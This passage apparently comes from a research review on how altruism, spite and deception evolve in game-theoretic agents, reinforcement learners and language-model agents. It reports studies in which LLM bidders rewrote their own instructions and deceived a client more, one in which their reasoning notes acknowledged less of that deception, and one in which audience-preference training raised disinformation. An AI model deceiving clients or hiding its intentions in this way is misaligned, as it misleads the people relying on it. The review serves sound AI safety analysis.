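Konrad and Morath present the model as an explanation for in-group altruism combined with hostility to outsiders. The model allows that combination but gives no reason to expect it. More of one means less of the other, and selection favors neither altruistic agents nor spiteful ones as long as both fight equally hard. The two types would look the same in the contest, but outside it only the spiteful agent would give up anything to harm a member of the other group.

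The weights also become tiny as the groups grow. The 2n contestants are the entire population, so the effect would presumably be smaller still if they also competed with agents outside the contest. However, the result does not need the lasting groups of Choi and Bowles's simulations, or their wars in which whole groups die. Konrad and Morath point out that the program could reshuffle all agents between contests without changing the result.

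They contrast their model with one by Eaton, Eswaran and Oxoby (2011), *Us and Them*, in which the population is infinite and preferences are visible. Agents in that model can both produce goods and take them from others. Altruism can evolve through one activity and spite through the other, so the same agent can be both altruistic and spiteful.

### False beliefs that lead to cooperation

Agents can also evolve to cooperate without caring about others' payoffs. In *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014), agents inherit a belief about the payoffs of the game they are playing. They try to maximize their own payoff according to this belief, but the real payoffs determine who reproduces.

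The simulation has 500 agents in a random network, each with three neighbors. Agents learn from experience how likely their neighbors are to cooperate, but never find out what they really earn. They interact about 30 times in an average lifetime, and one action in ten is the opposite of what they intended. In each cycle, a random 10% of agents die and their neighbors compete to fill the empty places with offspring. One birth in twenty changes the inherited belief slightly.

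Kaznatcheev and colleagues simulated agents that evolve beliefs about the game they are playing, which is always a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a friendly version, cooperation gives the partner 4.3 times what the cooperator gives up, and in a competitive version only 2.1 times. They ran each version ten times for 2,000 cycles. In the friendly version, most agents evolved beliefs under which cooperating was the only rational choice, and none saw the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the competitive version, most agents perceived the game correctly, and cooperation was much lower.

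An agent in the friendly population that suddenly saw the true payoffs could exploit its neighbors and do better for a while. As with selfish mutants on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, this advantage would fade once its offspring surrounded it. Theory for this kind of network predicts that cooperation survives when the benefit is more than three times the cost, and the two versions fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The results also fit Alger and Weibull's analysis, since neighbors are often relatives with similar beliefs.

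Kaznatcheev and colleagues also tested a different kind of error, in which some agents observed what a partner did but also counted what they would have done in its place, as if the partner were likely to be similar to them. This bias also promoted cooperation, but less than false beliefs about payoffs did.

False beliefs could replace both altruism and spite in the effort game. Suppose agents care only about themselves, but each inherits a belief about m that its partner can see. The true value of m is 6. The method used for the weight a gives a stable belief of about 6.55 when k is 0.5 and 6.32 when k is −0.5. An agent that overestimates the return on its effort works harder, and its partner's response makes the extra effort worthwhile in both games. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) also uses one general method to study how both overconfidence and preferences about other agents'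 payoffs evolve.

What evolves therefore depends partly on what the genome can encode. Selection may produce altruism or spite if the genome contains a weight on the partner's payoff, and a false but useful belief if it contains beliefs about payoffs. The cooperators in Kaznatcheev and colleagues' friendly world ignore their neighbors' payoffs when making decisions, so they would keep cooperating even if cooperation started to harm their neighbors, as long as the neighbors behaved as before.

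## Reinforcement learning experiments that evolve reward functions

The agents in the economic models already know the best way to satisfy their preferences, but reinforcement-learning agents have to find it by trial and error, and many never do. A search over reward functions therefore favors rewards that a particular kind of learner can use, and these can be quite different from the fitness they help increase.

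### Rewards that differ from fitness

The idea of evolving reward functions goes back at least to 1991, when Ackley and Littman let agents inherit a network that computed their rewards, as Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) recount in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the general framework that later researchers built on. Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), where they define the best reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

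In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a grid of nine cells with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it from any other cell. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Each worm eaten adds one point of fitness. The table shows average results over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
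|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one found | 0.15 | 0.99 | 408.7 |

"Novelty" is a reward for doing something the bird has not recently done in its current cell. A bird rewarded only for eating kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and usually got stuck. The best reward function put most of its weight on exploring, which does not directly increase fitness.

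In a second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still made hunger slightly less unpleasant when an agent opened a box, so agents practiced on empty boxes and were ready when food appeared.

Singh and colleagues searched almost exhaustively through reward functions instead of mutating and selecting them, and each of their agents lived alone. But a reward for other agents' success could come out best in such a search for the same reason that curiosity did, if a limited learner achieved higher fitness with it than with a direct reward for fitness.

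### Two games about apples

Wang and colleagues tested this with a population of 50 learning agents. The agents played in groups of five on a grid, with 1,000 steps per game and 500 games running in parallel. An agent got one point for each apple it collected.

In the game Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody leaves it to clean up a water source elsewhere. Cleaning earns nothing, and every game starts with so much waste that no apples grow. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when fewer apples are nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. An agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the group then ends up with fewer apples.

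In both games, an agent can also fine another player, which Wang and colleagues call tagging. Tagging takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from the victim, so agents can use it to punish free riders.

Each agent has a policy network that chooses its actions and learns from both its points in the game and its intrinsic reward. The outer loop is population-based training, which runs many learners at once and replaces weak ones with slightly changed copies of strong ones. Fitness is a running average of game points only. Each new game has a weight of 0.1%, so one lucky game hardly affects it.

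Unlike an animal's offspring, a copied agent also inherits what its parent has learned, so a mutated reward function usually starts with a policy trained under a different reward function.

### A reward function with 14 numbers

The intrinsic reward comes from a network with five inputs, one for each player's recent rewards. At every step, the program multiplies a player's record by 0.975 and adds any new points, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. The network has two units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the five records and adds a constant. With these sums written as s₁ and s₂, the intrinsic reward is

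v₁ × max(0, s₁) + v₂ × max(0, s₂).

The genome for this function consists of ten input weights, two constants, and both v₁ and v₂. A mutation to any of these values adds or subtracts 0.1. If the input weights are positive, a positive v₁ or v₂ rewards the agent for other players' success, and a negative one penalizes the agent for it.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version that used each player's expected future rewards as inputs. It generally did worse and was less stable, probably because these inputs mean little until the agents have learned to predict their rewards. The comparisons below use recent rewards unless stated otherwise.

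### Individual and shared reward networks

Wang and colleagues varied how the program chose partners and which score determined whether a reward network was copied. The last two columns describe the five players' total score.

| Reward network | Partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Similarly cooperative | No better | No better |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's score | Random | No better | Moderately better |
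| One per agent, selected on that agent's score | Similarly cooperative | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players, selected on their total score | Random | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, a group gets 400 points when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. When partners were random and each agent had its own reward network, evolution tended to produce selfish reward functions, as Hamilton's rule predicts for random partners.

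Matching cooperators with cooperators solved both games, but only if the agents had reward networks. Without reward networks, an agent learned only from its own points, which presumably taught it to free ride regardless of its partners.

The matching depends on a measure of cooperation that agents cannot fake. In Cleanup, the program measured how long each agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it rated an agent as more cooperative the further its score fell below the group's average. This measure is crude because an agent that had just lost 50 points to a fine would also look cooperative. Wang and colleagues consider the need for such a measure the main weakness of this solution, because learning agents in games like these don't normally have access to one.

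Sharing a reward network removes that requirement. Reward networks and policy networks form separate populations. For each game, the program draws five policies and gives them all the same reward network. It evaluates each policy by its own player's score and the reward network by the total score of all five players. It then returns the networks to their populations and forms new groupings for the next game.

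A policy that exploits other players can therefore still be copied. But it keeps learning from reward functions that were selected for how well groups did with them, which probably limits how selfish it can become.

The shared design changes two things at once. All five players have the same reward function, and the program selects that function on the group's score. Floreano and colleagues tested the corresponding factors separately in their robots, and either one alone was enough to produce useful signals. Wang and colleagues did not test five different reward networks all judged by the group's total. The robot results suggest that this could work but less efficiently, since a bad network would get the same score as the four good ones it played with.

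Shared networks did about as well as an aversion to unequal rewards that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand in 2018. Evolution produced the networks' social drive without anyone specifying its form.

### Fines between players

In Harvest, players fined each other more when they had individual reward networks than when they shared one. They also fined more when a network used expected rewards instead of recent ones. Fines were much less common in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues think the fines explain much of the difference in Harvest scores, because a fined player loses so many points.

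Each fine lowers the group's total by 51 points, so eight fines would cancel out everything a selfish group collects in Harvest. A shared reward network that encourages fining can spread only if the fines prevent enough overharvesting to make up for that loss. Hurting competitors can't help it spread either, because every player in the game has the same network.

With individual networks, a fine might spread as a form of spite. The threshold for a finite population gives a rough idea of whether it could. Among 50 agents, an attacker who loses 1 point has to remove more than 49 points from others. A fine removes 50, just above the threshold. Wang and colleagues did not make or test this calculation.

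But the advantage is tiny. A fine lowers the average score of the other 49 agents by 1.02 points and the attacker's by 1, so the attacker gains 0.02 points relative to the others. Picking an apple would gain it about 50 times as much. With 51 agents, the fine would bring no relative advantage, and in a larger population it would be a disadvantage. If the five players in a game had competed only with each other for places in the next generation, the threshold would have been 4 points, and the fine would have been well above it.

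Fines were thus close to neutral under individual selection, at least if agents were copied in proportion to their scores. This could help explain why fines were more common with individual networks, since selection would have done little to remove a mild preference for fining. Even a very mild preference could be enough to motivate fines. If an agent's intrinsic reward were simply a weight times another player's points, any weight below −0.02 would make a fine worth the points the agent lost by imposing it.

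But this explanation does not fit the shared networks that used expected rewards. The program selected them on the group's total reward, yet their players fined each other more in Harvest than players whose shared network used recent rewards. Unreliable predictions may have caused the extra fines. Some fines may also have been punishment that kept others from overharvesting, and a count of fines cannot distinguish such punishment from spite.

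Attack damage also affected behavior in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). At full damage, an attack killed any agent within range. Halving the damage led agents to attack much less often and left the population larger. Halving it again made little difference.

### Different drives for different games

The shared networks that solved the two games had different weights. In Cleanup, one of the two units had almost no influence on the reward, and Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large but had opposite signs. The researchers suggest that this game needed a more complex reward function to keep agents from taking too many apples.

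An example with invented numbers shows how opposite signs could do this. Suppose S is the sum of all the players' recent rewards. One unit adds S to the intrinsic reward, and the other subtracts 2 for every point by which S exceeds 10:

intrinsic reward = S − 2 × max(0, S − 10).

The reward rises to 10 as S rises to 10, then falls back to 0 when S reaches 20. An agent with this function likes to see others do well until S reaches 10. Beyond that, it gives their rewards a weight of −1, which counts as a spiteful preference. In Harvest, such a preference could protect the apples by making every agent dislike rapid picking. If apples never ran out, the same preference would give agents a reason to hold each other back for no benefit.

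Selection on a group's score can therefore produce negative weights on others' rewards, and whether a negative weight is harmful depends on the environment. Wang and colleagues compared the evolved weights but did not test how a reward network from one game performed in the other, so we cannot judge from their results how far these drives would carry over to new situations.

### What the agents could not do

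The reward networks received the other players' exact rewards. Outside such a simulation, an agent would have to infer these from the other players' behavior, and those players could then gain by appearing worse off than they were. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the exact rewards with a noisy signal, such as a smile or a frown, and mention deception as a possible further step. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) looks for cooperation between agents that cannot observe each other's rewards.

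Agents also had little opportunity to evolve favoritism. The program chose partners at random, so apart from the agent's own record, no input consistently belonged to a particular player or kind of player. Wang and colleagues attribute the arbitrary positive values of the input weights to this. The agents had no tags, and when players shared a reward network, no game included outsiders. Groups with different reward networks never met, so group-level selection could not favor hostility between them as it did in Choi and Bowles's simulated wars.

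The networks' small size made them easier to interpret, because a researcher can look at 14 numbers and at least guess what they do. A reward function complex enough to recognize people and their needs would be much harder to interpret, and a harmful preference in it might show up only in the agent's behavior.

### Later searches for social rewards

Several researchers have since tried to get social behavior without evolving reward functions. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents random and uncertain social preferences during training, and they learned to reciprocate and form teams. *IQ-Flow* (2023) has an outer loop that adjusts agents' external incentives, but it uses gradients instead of mutation and selection. The agents remain self-interested, and the incentives make it in their interest to cooperate. *Integrated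 Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still relied on hand-designed preferences.

Muszyński and colleagues searched for reward functions using the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions and rewarded the learner, which played on the right, whenever the ball was in certain regions. This allowed eight reward functions, which the program compared on three goals: winning, losing, and keeping the ball in play for as long as possible. The researchers called the third goal cooperation.

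The reward function that survived rewarded the learner both while the ball was between the paddles and when the ball got past its opponent, so the learner was rewarded as long as it didn't miss the ball. This led to long rallies, but it also gave the learner a reason to beat the player it was supposed to cooperate with. A natural choice for cooperation would have been to reward the learner only while the ball was between the paddles.

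*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) provides the clearest case of negative social rewards. Its simulated animals have no explicit fitness score. They gain energy by eating and lose it by moving. Their chance of giving birth depends on their energy, and their chance of dying depends on their energy and age. Each animal inherits four reward weights, for eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators. Newborns inherit no learned behavior, so each must learn from its own rewards.

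Kanagawa and Doya ran the default version five times, for about 10 million steps each, or nearly 500 generations of prey. In most runs, the prey evolved to find other prey rewarding and gathered in groups. But in the run the researchers analyzed most closely, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One stayed in larger groups. The other mostly disliked being near other prey, was more solitary, and turned away from predators more strongly. The second lineage eventually outnumbered the first.

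Less food led to more negative social rewards, probably because a neighbor is then mainly a competitor for food. More capable predators made the company of other prey more rewarding. The same search produced sociable or unsociable animals depending on the dangers they faced, and sometimes both in the same population.

The weight applies to how close another animal is, not to how well it is doing, and prey in this simulation cannot attack each other. An animal with a negative weight moves away from others, which is different from wanting to harm them. Kanagawa and Doya's results therefore show that antisocial rewards can evolve in learning agents, but not that spiteful ones do.

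### Rewards that match genetic fitness

Other researchers skip the outer loop by writing a reward function that already matches what evolution would select for. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau and colleagues add every other agent's payoff to an agent's reward, weighted by the proportion of genes the two agents share. They tested this with 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents learned to cooperate with those whose proportion of shared genes exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit.

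Rosseau and colleagues say that this matches Hamilton's rule, but the shared proportion is not quite the relatedness in that rule, which is measured relative to the population average. In their population, the average shared proportion is one half if each agent's match with itself is included. Two agents that share three of their six genes therefore have a relatedness of zero. If helping costs 1 point and provides 3, the hand-written reward favors helping in this case, but Hamilton's rule does not. Selection in the same population might also favor harming agents that share fewer than three genes. The hand-written reward cannot produce this preference because its weights never fall below zero.

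Agents can still become violent without negative weights. Rosseau and colleagues expect distantly related agents to attack each other when resources are scarce, but they have not tested this. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) observed something similar in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent's reward is the number of copies of its genes that are alive. In their simplest world, five families compete for food on a grid. Agents share either all their genes or none, so members of other families have a weight of exactly zero. An agent can attack a neighbor, and if the neighbor dies, the attacker gets half the food the neighbor had collected.

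The agents first learned that attacking members of other families was always beneficial. Once they became good enough at finding food to reproduce, they met relatives more often and attacked them too, and violence within families peaked. They then learned to recognize and spare their relatives while still attacking strangers. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to the next generation.

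The agents killed strangers to take their food. This reward function gave a stranger's suffering a weight of zero, so causing it neither raised nor lowered an agent's reward.

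## Language-model agents that revise their strategies under competition

The learning agents in the apple games had to find out by trial and error what their rewards favored. An agent built on a large language model has already learned a fair amount about lying, bargaining and loyalty from the enormous amount of text the model was trained on. Its behavior also depends on written instructions, which it can rewrite after reading a record of its results. Researchers have made such agents compete and described the resulting changes as evolution, although in one case no agents were copied.

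### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder plays a junior developer who needs at least $3,500 and 21 days, and the other a senior developer who needs $6,500 and 10 days. Neither bidder can meet both conditions, so an honest bid from either has an obvious weakness.

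The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders claim. Its instructions are to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, the value of the offer, and how trustworthy the bidder sounds. GPT-4o also plays an auditor, which compares every statement with the bidder's private profile and counts the false claims but does not influence who wins.

After a session, one of the two bidders reads the record, works out why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. The prompt for this step doesn't mention honesty or deception. The table shows results for bidders whose original instructions didn't mention deception either.

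| Model | Sessions won | Sessions with deception | Turns with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

All six models won more often and deceived more after the revision. But every model was already deceiving the client in at least 84% of sessions before it, so the revision did not introduce deception.

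The rise in win rates may be partly due to a change of format. The "before" figures come from sessions in which each bidder makes a single proposal, and the two bidders together won only 4% to 12% of these. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened in the others, although the client's instructions require it to name a winner. They also tested unrevised bidders in live debates, where the two win rates always add up to 100%. GPT-5 won 16% to 18% of the debates reported for it as first bidder. The description of the revision procedure suggests that the "after" sessions were also longer exchanges.

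The share of deceptive turns has a similar problem. When a bidder speaks only once, the share of sessions with deception and the share of turns with deception should be equal, but for GPT-5 they are 94% and 64%.

### Agents told to win honestly

Ying and colleagues also tried steering how agents revised their strategies. They prompted agents on the honesty-guided path not to lie, warning that getting caught would ruin their reputation, and prompted agents on the deception-guided path to win at all costs. These tests covered ten scenarios and three models (Gemini, Qwen and Kimi), and all the agents had permission to deceive.

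Honesty-guided agents often won, and Gemini won every session, but about 40% of the agents' turns still contained deception. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 on the neutral path. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But they define the count as a measure of deceptive claims, so the agents seem to have made more false claims in fewer turns.

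The researchers then applied strategies developed in one scenario to the nine others. Unrevised agents won 11% to 22% of the time. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won every time, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new tasks better than honesty. For Qwen, the difference is three scenarios out of nine, and its honesty-guided strategy was only nominally honest.

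### Whether deception was evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues call deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy". In a large population of equally matched deceptive bidders, each would win half its contests on average. Deception is therefore stable if a lone honest bidder would win fewer than half its contests against them, and unstable if it would win more.

The experiment did not measure this number. One bidder revised its instructions once, no agent reproduced, and nobody placed an honest newcomer among deceivers. Gemini's perfect record on the honesty-guided path would resemble a successful invasion by an honest agent, but Gemini was not honest.

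Any answer would also depend on the client, which can't check claims and never learns that a winner failed to deliver. In several earlier models of deception, deceivers did worse when others learned to spot them or spent resources investigating. Ying and colleagues list the absence of long-term reputation among their study's limitations.

GPT-4o served as both client and auditor, so the two could share blind spots. A human check reduces this concern. Two experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice in 96% of them. They also mostly agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests that people reading the same unverified transcripts would choose the same bidders, though they might choose differently if they could ask for references.

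*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports a test of this missing kind, though for aggression instead of deception. Four language models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and turned them into code. Populations of 12 agents then evolved, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, until only one attitude remained. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across 12 combinations of model and prompt.

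| Aggressive agents at the start | Expected by chance | All moves carried out correctly | 10% chance of reversing each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggression did worse than chance in every combination, even when it started with a large majority. With errors, an aggressive majority did better than chance in three combinations, all with Gemini models. A common strategy can therefore still be open to invasion, and whether it is can depend on the error rate.

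Group size may matter too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026) simulated agents that used strategies written by language models and imitated others who had earned more. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether his own results differed because of the larger populations or the different selection process.

### Models trained on what an audience prefers

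Unlike the bidders, which changed only their instructions, the models in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) were themselves changed by training. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who said which message they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model to make the majority's choice more likely. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

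The next table shows how often a separate check by GPT-4o found harmful content before and after the second kind of training.

| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
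| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The 188.6% rise in disinformation cited in the study's summary is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8%.

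The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen, which was trained by a different method.

Harm and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation after training, but they beat its original pitches only 50.5% of the time, which is almost no advantage. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from the audience's preferences and how much from the training itself.

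The simulated audience seems to somewhat resemble a real one. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

### Cooperation passed on as advice

In an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents survived or disappeared according to their scores. Twelve agents started with ten units each and met in pairs, where one agent could give units to the other, who received twice as many. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how generous the recipient had recently been to another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies.

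Over ten generations, giving increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little among those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined among those based on GPT-4o. However, it increased in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of giving is bound to end in mutual defection.

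These models are now old, and their ranking has not predicted how their makers' later models rank. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tests, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four newer models, although the game was different. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) continues this work by studying when public gossip can support giving among self-interested agents.

It is also unclear how much of the increase in cooperation was due to selection. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors' generosity rose in six generations, compared with two for GPT-4o. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous than their advisers. Cooperation could have increased among Claude agents partly because Claude tends to write generous strategies.

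### Separating revision from selection

Biologists separate these two causes with an equation named after George Price. If z is a trait, such as the share of its units an agent gives away, and w is the number of copies an agent leaves, including itself if it survives, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if agents with a high z leave more copies. The second is the effect of changes made in copying. Δz is the average difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent, and w̄ is the average of w.

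Suppose six of 12 agents give 40% and the other six give 60%. The generous half survives, and each survivor advises one newcomer, who gives 65%. The average rises from 50% to 62.5%. Selection accounts for 10 points of the increase and the newcomers' revisions for the other 2.5.

When the robots reproduced, the program flipped bits at random, whether or not the change would raise a robot's score. Selection among those changes produced better foraging or dimmer lights near the food. In *Evolving Deception*, no agent left more copies than another, so the first term is zero and the whole change comes from revision. A bidder already has a concept of lying, and when it reviews a loss it can predict that a promise would have won. It can make a change in one revision that random mutation might take many generations to produce.

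El and Zou's method lies in between. The audience chooses between messages the model already produces, somewhat as selection acts on existing variants. But the method has no population of competing models, and training on one preferred message can affect what the model writes about every other product or candidate.

This difference also limits what Hamilton's rule can predict, since relatedness matters only when it affects which agents get copied. A bidder told to maximize its own utility will try to beat its opponent even if both run on the same model.

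*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to genetic selection. Its markets contained 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All were based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word).

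When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a profitable agent's instructions. The model that rewrote the instructions was told only to introduce variation. The agents knew nothing about payments or bankruptcy, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not strategize. In a third, neutral version, the program removed two random agents per round and randomly chose whose instructions to rewrite for their replacements. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

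| Market | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The second market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less survived longer and also made more mistakes. An agent that writes 309 tokens loses about 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that writes 160 tokens loses 60 units per round and lasts until the seventeenth. In eight of ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

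When parents are chosen at random, the selection term averages zero, so the neutral version estimates the effect of rewriting alone. Accuracy rose by 29 points in that version. The increase wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but if the effect is real, more than half of the improvement in the first market could have occurred without selection. In the second market, selection acted against this tendency and outweighed it.

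The experiment shows that selection can produce a harmful trait that no agent planned, although a wrong sum is not a lie and these agents interacted only by competing for places. Reflection leaves more evidence of what agents intend. On the neutral path, Ying and colleagues found that Gemini had explicitly decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, so someone reading their notes could have predicted the deception. But such notes become less reliable under pressure. After deception-guided revision, Gemini acknowledged only 67% of the deception that the auditor identified, and Qwen 70%.

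### Group labels and costly harm

Unlike these experiments, *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a tag. It used 18 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups, such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points between one member of their own group and one outsider. Chen then tested each agent in separate decisions.

When the agent could not keep any points, a label alone often produced strong favoritism. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a large effect, the label gave insiders a median of about 6 more points than outsiders, out of 10. The effect shrank to about 2 points when agents could keep points for themselves. Experience then mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of shared history added 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism, which extended to strangers with the same label.

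To find out what the agents had learned from this history, Chen replaced it with invented records. When everyone in the record had shared equally, favoritism was close to zero. When the agent's own group had favored the other group, the agent did the same in all 18 models. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behavior they observe and have no fixed preference for their own group.

Some of the newest models show how much favoritism depends on the starting point. GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in 590 of 592 replies after real play, so the record contained no favoritism for it to imitate. Given an invented record in which each group favored itself, it favored its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 also shared equally after real play, but with the same kind of invented record its favoritism rose to only 0.8 points.

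Ethnocentric agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid inherit their rule and keep it for life. Chen's agents learn theirs from one another within a few rounds, so favoritism could spread through a population without any agent reproducing more than the others. It could disappear just as quickly if the agents saw different behavior. An individual's past behavior can also outweigh its group label. When an insider had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest still favored the insider.

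Favoritism also affects whom models believe. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that language models were less likely to follow a majority from another group, even when the groups were only called Blue and Green. The models did not discount human majorities in this way, but being in the same group as the majority increased conformity most when its members were AIs.

There is less evidence that agents in these populations accept a loss to harm others. Chen's agents punished mainly by withholding points. After two members of their own group had targeted them, agents gave those members almost nothing, and most kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points when dividing them among others. Nearly all gave up a point to publicly disavow a group member caught cheating, but this did not directly take points from the cheat.

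Vallinder and Hughes let agents punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Gemini agents in 14.29%. When punishment was available, Claude's average wealth increased, but Gemini's fell substantially.

Selection probably did not favor Gemini's punishments for their direct effect, because they fell short of the threshold for spite. Among 12 agents, one that gives up 1 unit must destroy more than 11 to gain on its average rival, and here it destroyed 2. Agents close to the cutoff for survival might still have gained by punishing, and punishment could also have helped the punisher if it had made others more generous. If neither happened, the habit probably came from how Gemini responded to the offer of punishment, and it made the agents that punished less likely to survive.

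## What the studies warn about evolving drives for caring AI

A designer who wants to evolve an AI system's social drives has to choose a score, decide which agents meet and set a rule for copying them. The researchers in these studies made the same choices for other reasons, and some of their populations became antisocial although nobody had asked for it. Their results support a warning that can be put as an argument:

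1. An outer loop keeps the reward functions whose learners score well, whatever else those functions lead agents to do.
2. When agents interact, each agent's score depends partly on the others, and its number of copies often depends on how their scores compare with its own.
3. Under several conditions that a designer might easily choose, an agent gains by hiding information, weakening rivals or refusing to help outsiders.
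4. A search under those conditions can therefore keep drives that cause such behavior, even if the designer hoped for compassion.

The studies support the claim about conditions well, at least for simple agents. The inference from behavior to drives is weaker, because only a few of the experiments evolved reward functions and none tried to produce an agent that cares about people. In the table, "tested" means researchers ran or solved a model with that feature, and "inferred" means the claim applies a result to a new setting.

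| Design choice | Trait it can favor | Supporting evidence | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking agents against few rivals | Spite, or harm that pays by weakening rivals | Smead and Forber's small populations (tested); evolved reward functions (inferred) | More rivals for the same places (tested); a fixed standard instead of a ranking (inferred) |
| Competition among unrelated agents | Hiding useful information, perhaps misleading others | Robots with blue lights (tested); evolved reward functions (inferred) | Clones or group scores (tested in robots); a shared reward network with a group score (tested in the apple games) |
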